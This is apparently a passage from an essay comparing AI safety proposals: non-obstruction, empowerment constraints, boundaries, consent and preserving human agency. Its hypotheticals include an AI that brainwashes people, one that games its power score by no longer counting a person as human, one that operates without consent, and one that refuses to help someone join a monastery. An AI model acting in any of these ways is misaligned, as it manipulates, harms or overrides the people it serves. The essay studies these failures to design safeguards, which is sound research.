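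Turner acknowledges a further weakness in the comparison with an AI that is off. If a different AI was about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone first counts as non-obstructive. So does an AI that does nothing. One critic therefore preferred to aim for an AI that tries to do what people want, since this should improve their lives, not merely avoid making them worse.

Comparing with the AI being off does have the advantage that an AI can usually meet the standard. Heitzig and Potham warn in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that a requirement for people's power never to fall over time, or never to fall below its starting level, might be impossible to satisfy. They also describe a constraint within which an AI could help its user. The AI may take an action only if:

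expected value of −2^(−L) in the next state ≥ −2^(−η · P) / (1 − γᵣ)

L is long-term power, and P is people's combined power now. The right-hand side is the score for a future in which combined power stays at today's level forever.

Suppose there is one person with 2 bits, η, ξ and ρ are all 1, and γᵣ is 0.9. The right-hand side is −0.25/0.1 = −2.5. If an incurable illness is about to reduce the person to 1 bit permanently, the left-hand side is −0.5/0.1 = −5 whatever the AI does, so even doing nothing violates the constraint. Under non-obstruction, the AI could at least do nothing, because the person would be just as ill without the AI. But doing nothing isn't always possible, since a robot halfway through an operation can't simply stop.

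The constraint also uses combined power, so it isn't a floor for each person. One person could still lose options if others gained enough.

Nobody could check every goal for every person in advance. Turner advises building an AI that lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them, so that they can intervene when it gets in their way. This isn't enough if the AI acts too fast for anyone to correct it. A correctable AI could also still do harm. Turner imagines one that hurts one random person a day but never resists being switched off.

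### Asking first

Turner holds that we care only about an AI's effect on our ability to get what we want, not about how the AI produces that effect. For someone who thinks in terms of boundaries, the method is often all that matters. Suppose a surgical robot removes the same tumour from two patients, one who agreed to the operation and one who was held down. If they recover equally well, any measure based only on what they can do afterwards gives both operations the same score.

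A measure that also covers the time before the operation shows a difference between asking first and operating without asking, but a small one. Suppose the operation gives a patient 1 extra bit of power on each of the next 1,000 days. If the robot asks first and accepts the answer, the patient also has an extra bit on the day they decide, because they can have the operation or refuse it. If 10% of patients would refuse, asking gives an average total of 0.9 · 1,000 + 1 = 901 bits over the whole period, while operating on everyone gives 1,000. A robot that maximises this total asks only when it is almost sure the patient will agree, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusal.

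A defender of option measures could reply that avoiding surgery without consent is itself a goal. Turner's framework allows this because he models events as a tree in which only one path leads to each outcome, so a goal can depend on how things came about. Forcing the operation on someone cuts their chance of attaining this goal from 1 to 0, and a floor on the chance of attaining each goal would forbid it. This works only because the designer has written the boundary into the list of goals. A sum over goals would still let the robot perform the surgery if the other gains were large enough.

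A consent condition would require the patient's answer to determine whether the operation happens, so a robot that asks and then operates regardless of the answer fails. The answer must also come from the patient's own way of deciding, which Critch requires when he distinguishes opening a boundary from violating it. This rules out drugging the patient before asking. The robot must not have lied about the operation, and agreement to one operation must not count as agreement to another. The designer also needs a rule for unconscious patients.

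It can be hard to tell when a decision is really someone's own. One commenter on the blogger's proposal asked what an AI devoted to empowering them would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, they decided they wanted to die. When Zhao took up this example, the blogger answered that a properly aligned AI would prevent suicide. The blogger described Bob, who is happy until a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour that makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would have wanted the AI to step in. Zhao objected that euthanasia is legal in several countries and can be the right choice.

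Critch's concepts help separate these cases. The cosmic ray changed Bob's brain without passing through his senses, which gives the AI a reason to doubt that the wish is his own. Nothing similar happened to the person who made up their mind over 500 years. An AI that looked only at empowerment would treat both alike, since each would go from many options to none. But the boundary view has trouble here too. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked whether euthanasia must always be a violation if the body's boundary is defined by the continuation of life.

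Davidad thinks Critch's boundary protocols, which would allow for consent, would be strictly better than his own version of boundaries if they work out. The same reader suggests that until somebody formalises the protocols, designers could build AI systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects. This would be much easier to put into practice, since most legal systems already have rules about consent to surgery, for example. But the protection would vary from country to country and be only as good as the law.

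### Protecting what people want

Consent means little if an AI can first change what someone wants. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Position* (2024) that an AI can be truthful and do exactly what people intend and still be unsafe, because people's intentions can be manipulated. They think preserving people's long-term agency is a more robust standard, and that designers may need to optimise for it separately. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that people lack biological and psychological mechanisms to protect them from losing agency.

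Their definition of an agency-preserving interaction looks forward. What matters is an explicit evaluation of how the interaction will affect the person's agency later on, not whether it matches what they intend now. A simple rule of this kind would be:

expected future agency after the interaction ≥ expected future agency without it

The earlier version also argues that AI systems, rather than people, will increasingly have to make these evaluations. This follows from the premise, because someone whose intentions an AI has already changed is in a poor position to notice the change.

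The premise is plausible, since Sharma and colleagues found that people rated conversations in which they had adopted false beliefs higher than average. But whether a separate aim of preserving agency helps depends on how the designer measures agency. If an AI persuades the person in the hall to want the office instead of the kitchen, they can still walk to either, so their empowerment is still 2 bits. An AI that measured agency by empowerment would freely change people's intentions as long as it kept their options available.

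It might even have a reason to change them. One critic of empowerment as an objective compared two AIs. The first gathers resources on Monday and gives them to someone on Tuesday. The second spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, and from Tuesday the person gathers more resources themselves. The critic didn't see how the formula would favour the first AI. The blogger replied that a superhuman AI could make the person rich more effectively by doing it directly. That may be true, but it shows only that brainwashing isn't the most efficient method. The objective doesn't penalise brainwashing, so an AI that could easily do both would have a reason to.

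Non-obstruction does better because it judges the result by the goal the person started with. In Turner's example, someone asks an AI for help buying shoes. If they end up with blue shoes no matter what they wanted beforehand, the AI has probably manipulated them. Suppose they were equally likely to want any of ten colours. Their purchase gives log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits of information about what they wanted if they choose for themselves, but none if they always buy blue.

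Good advice can also fail this test. If the other nine pairs fall apart in the rain, an honest shop assistant will also send everyone home with the blue ones. To distinguish this advice from manipulation, the AI has to know that the person cared more about dry feet than about the colour. Turner reports a similar observation by Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that the strongest protection against manipulation requires knowledge of human values. An AI that protects people's intentions therefore has to guess at their preferences, which the focus on options or boundaries was meant to avoid.

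Letting the AI do the evaluating is also risky. Someone who wants to join a monastery will give up many later choices, and an AI that forecasts a loss of agency may decline to help or try to talk them out of it. In trying to protect the person's agency, the AI would then be doing what Mitelut and colleagues wanted to prevent. It could instead share its forecast and leave the decision to the person, but this protects only people whose judgment the AI hasn't already distorted.

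### Finding the people to protect

All these safeguards assume that the AI knows where the people are. In the gridworlds, the researchers told the assistant which moving object was the human. One reader of *AvE* liked the idea of increasing people's control over the future but doubted that methods that must explicitly pick out a human would scale to superhuman AI. The reader also expected accurate models of people to be hard to get, and an AI needs them to work out what people could really achieve.

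A mistake here could undo everything else. Another commenter worries that a superintelligent AI told to seek agency for others might seek only pictures of agency. An objective that adds up everyone's empowerment would reward this. If the AI's model counted simulated figures as people, creating 1,000 of them with four possible moves each would add 2,000 bits to the total.

Heitzig and Potham's formula has the opposite problem, because leaving a person out raises the total. Suppose three people have 1 bit of power each and a fourth has none. With ξ = 2, their combined power is −log₂(3/4 + 1), or about −0.81 bits. If the AI's model stops counting the fourth person as human, the total rises to −log₂(3/4), or about 0.42 bits, the same as if the AI had given that person unlimited power. The formula takes the list of people as given, so the AI can exploit this only if it can influence the list.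 But Heitzig and Potham warn that flaws in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and "wishful thinking". They also expect disputes over who counts as human when such systems operate on a very large scale.

Definitions of boundaries were meant to help with this by picking out living systems in raw data. So far, programs that search for boundaries also pick out flames and treat agents that share resources as one. Davidad hopes that building a general concept of boundaries into how an AI models the world would make the AI more likely to recognise the beings that matter morally. But his main plan is for people to help build the model, with boundaries perhaps added as a layer of interpretation on top.

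He also suggests using boundaries to identify humans and then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI could predict them so well that it would otherwise see them as scripted characters. In the same dialogue, Lakin raises the difficulty that if you could simulate someone from a detailed brain scan, that person would no longer be sovereign from your perspective and the idea of a boundary would no longer apply. On that view, boundaries would be least useful to the most capable AIs, which people most need protection from. Critch's formula for infiltration doesn't have this problem, because it depends on what reaches a person's inside, not on what an observer knows about it.

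The commenter who worries about facsimiles puts more hope in causal methods for discovering agents. These identify agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions had different effects. If the robot rewires the door buttons in the hall, the person will learn to press different ones, while a spring that pulls a door shut will keep pulling. The test could help screen out pictures of people, which don't adapt to anything. But a trading program that retrains itself every night would pass, and a patient under anaesthetic would fail until it wore off. Even if a causal method can find agents, somebody still has to decide which of them deserve protection and make sure they stay protected while asleep.

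### What boundary rules need in return

A rule against crossing boundaries also has gaps, and measures of options can fill some of them. The robot that locks someone in the hall and passes meals through a hatch satisfies both the rule and davidad's short list of constructive goals, but a measure of options would immediately show the problem.

A designer could add freedom of movement to the list, but would then have to think of companionship, work, privacy and so on. A measure of options doesn't need a separate entry for every kind of deprivation, but its model must include the relevant outcomes.

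At his most ambitious, Davidad wants boundaries to support a rule against excluding humans from cooperation, which goes beyond leaving people intact. Suppose AI systems ran a town's shops, banks and employers and dealt only with each other. The residents' bodies would be untouched, but nobody would hire them or sell them anything. To detect this exclusion, an AI would have to look at what the residents could still do.

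A designer who combines a boundary rule with a floor on options has to decide which takes priority. A hunger striker who keeps refusing food will die within weeks and lose every option. If the floor is the options the striker had at the start, the AI has a reason to feed them through a tube, which the boundary rule forbids. If the floor is the options they would have without the AI, the conflict disappears, because the AI isn't starving them. But then the AI has no duty to bring food to someone who is starving against their will. These two people differ in whether they would accept food, which can't be determined from the number of options they have left or the state of their bodies.
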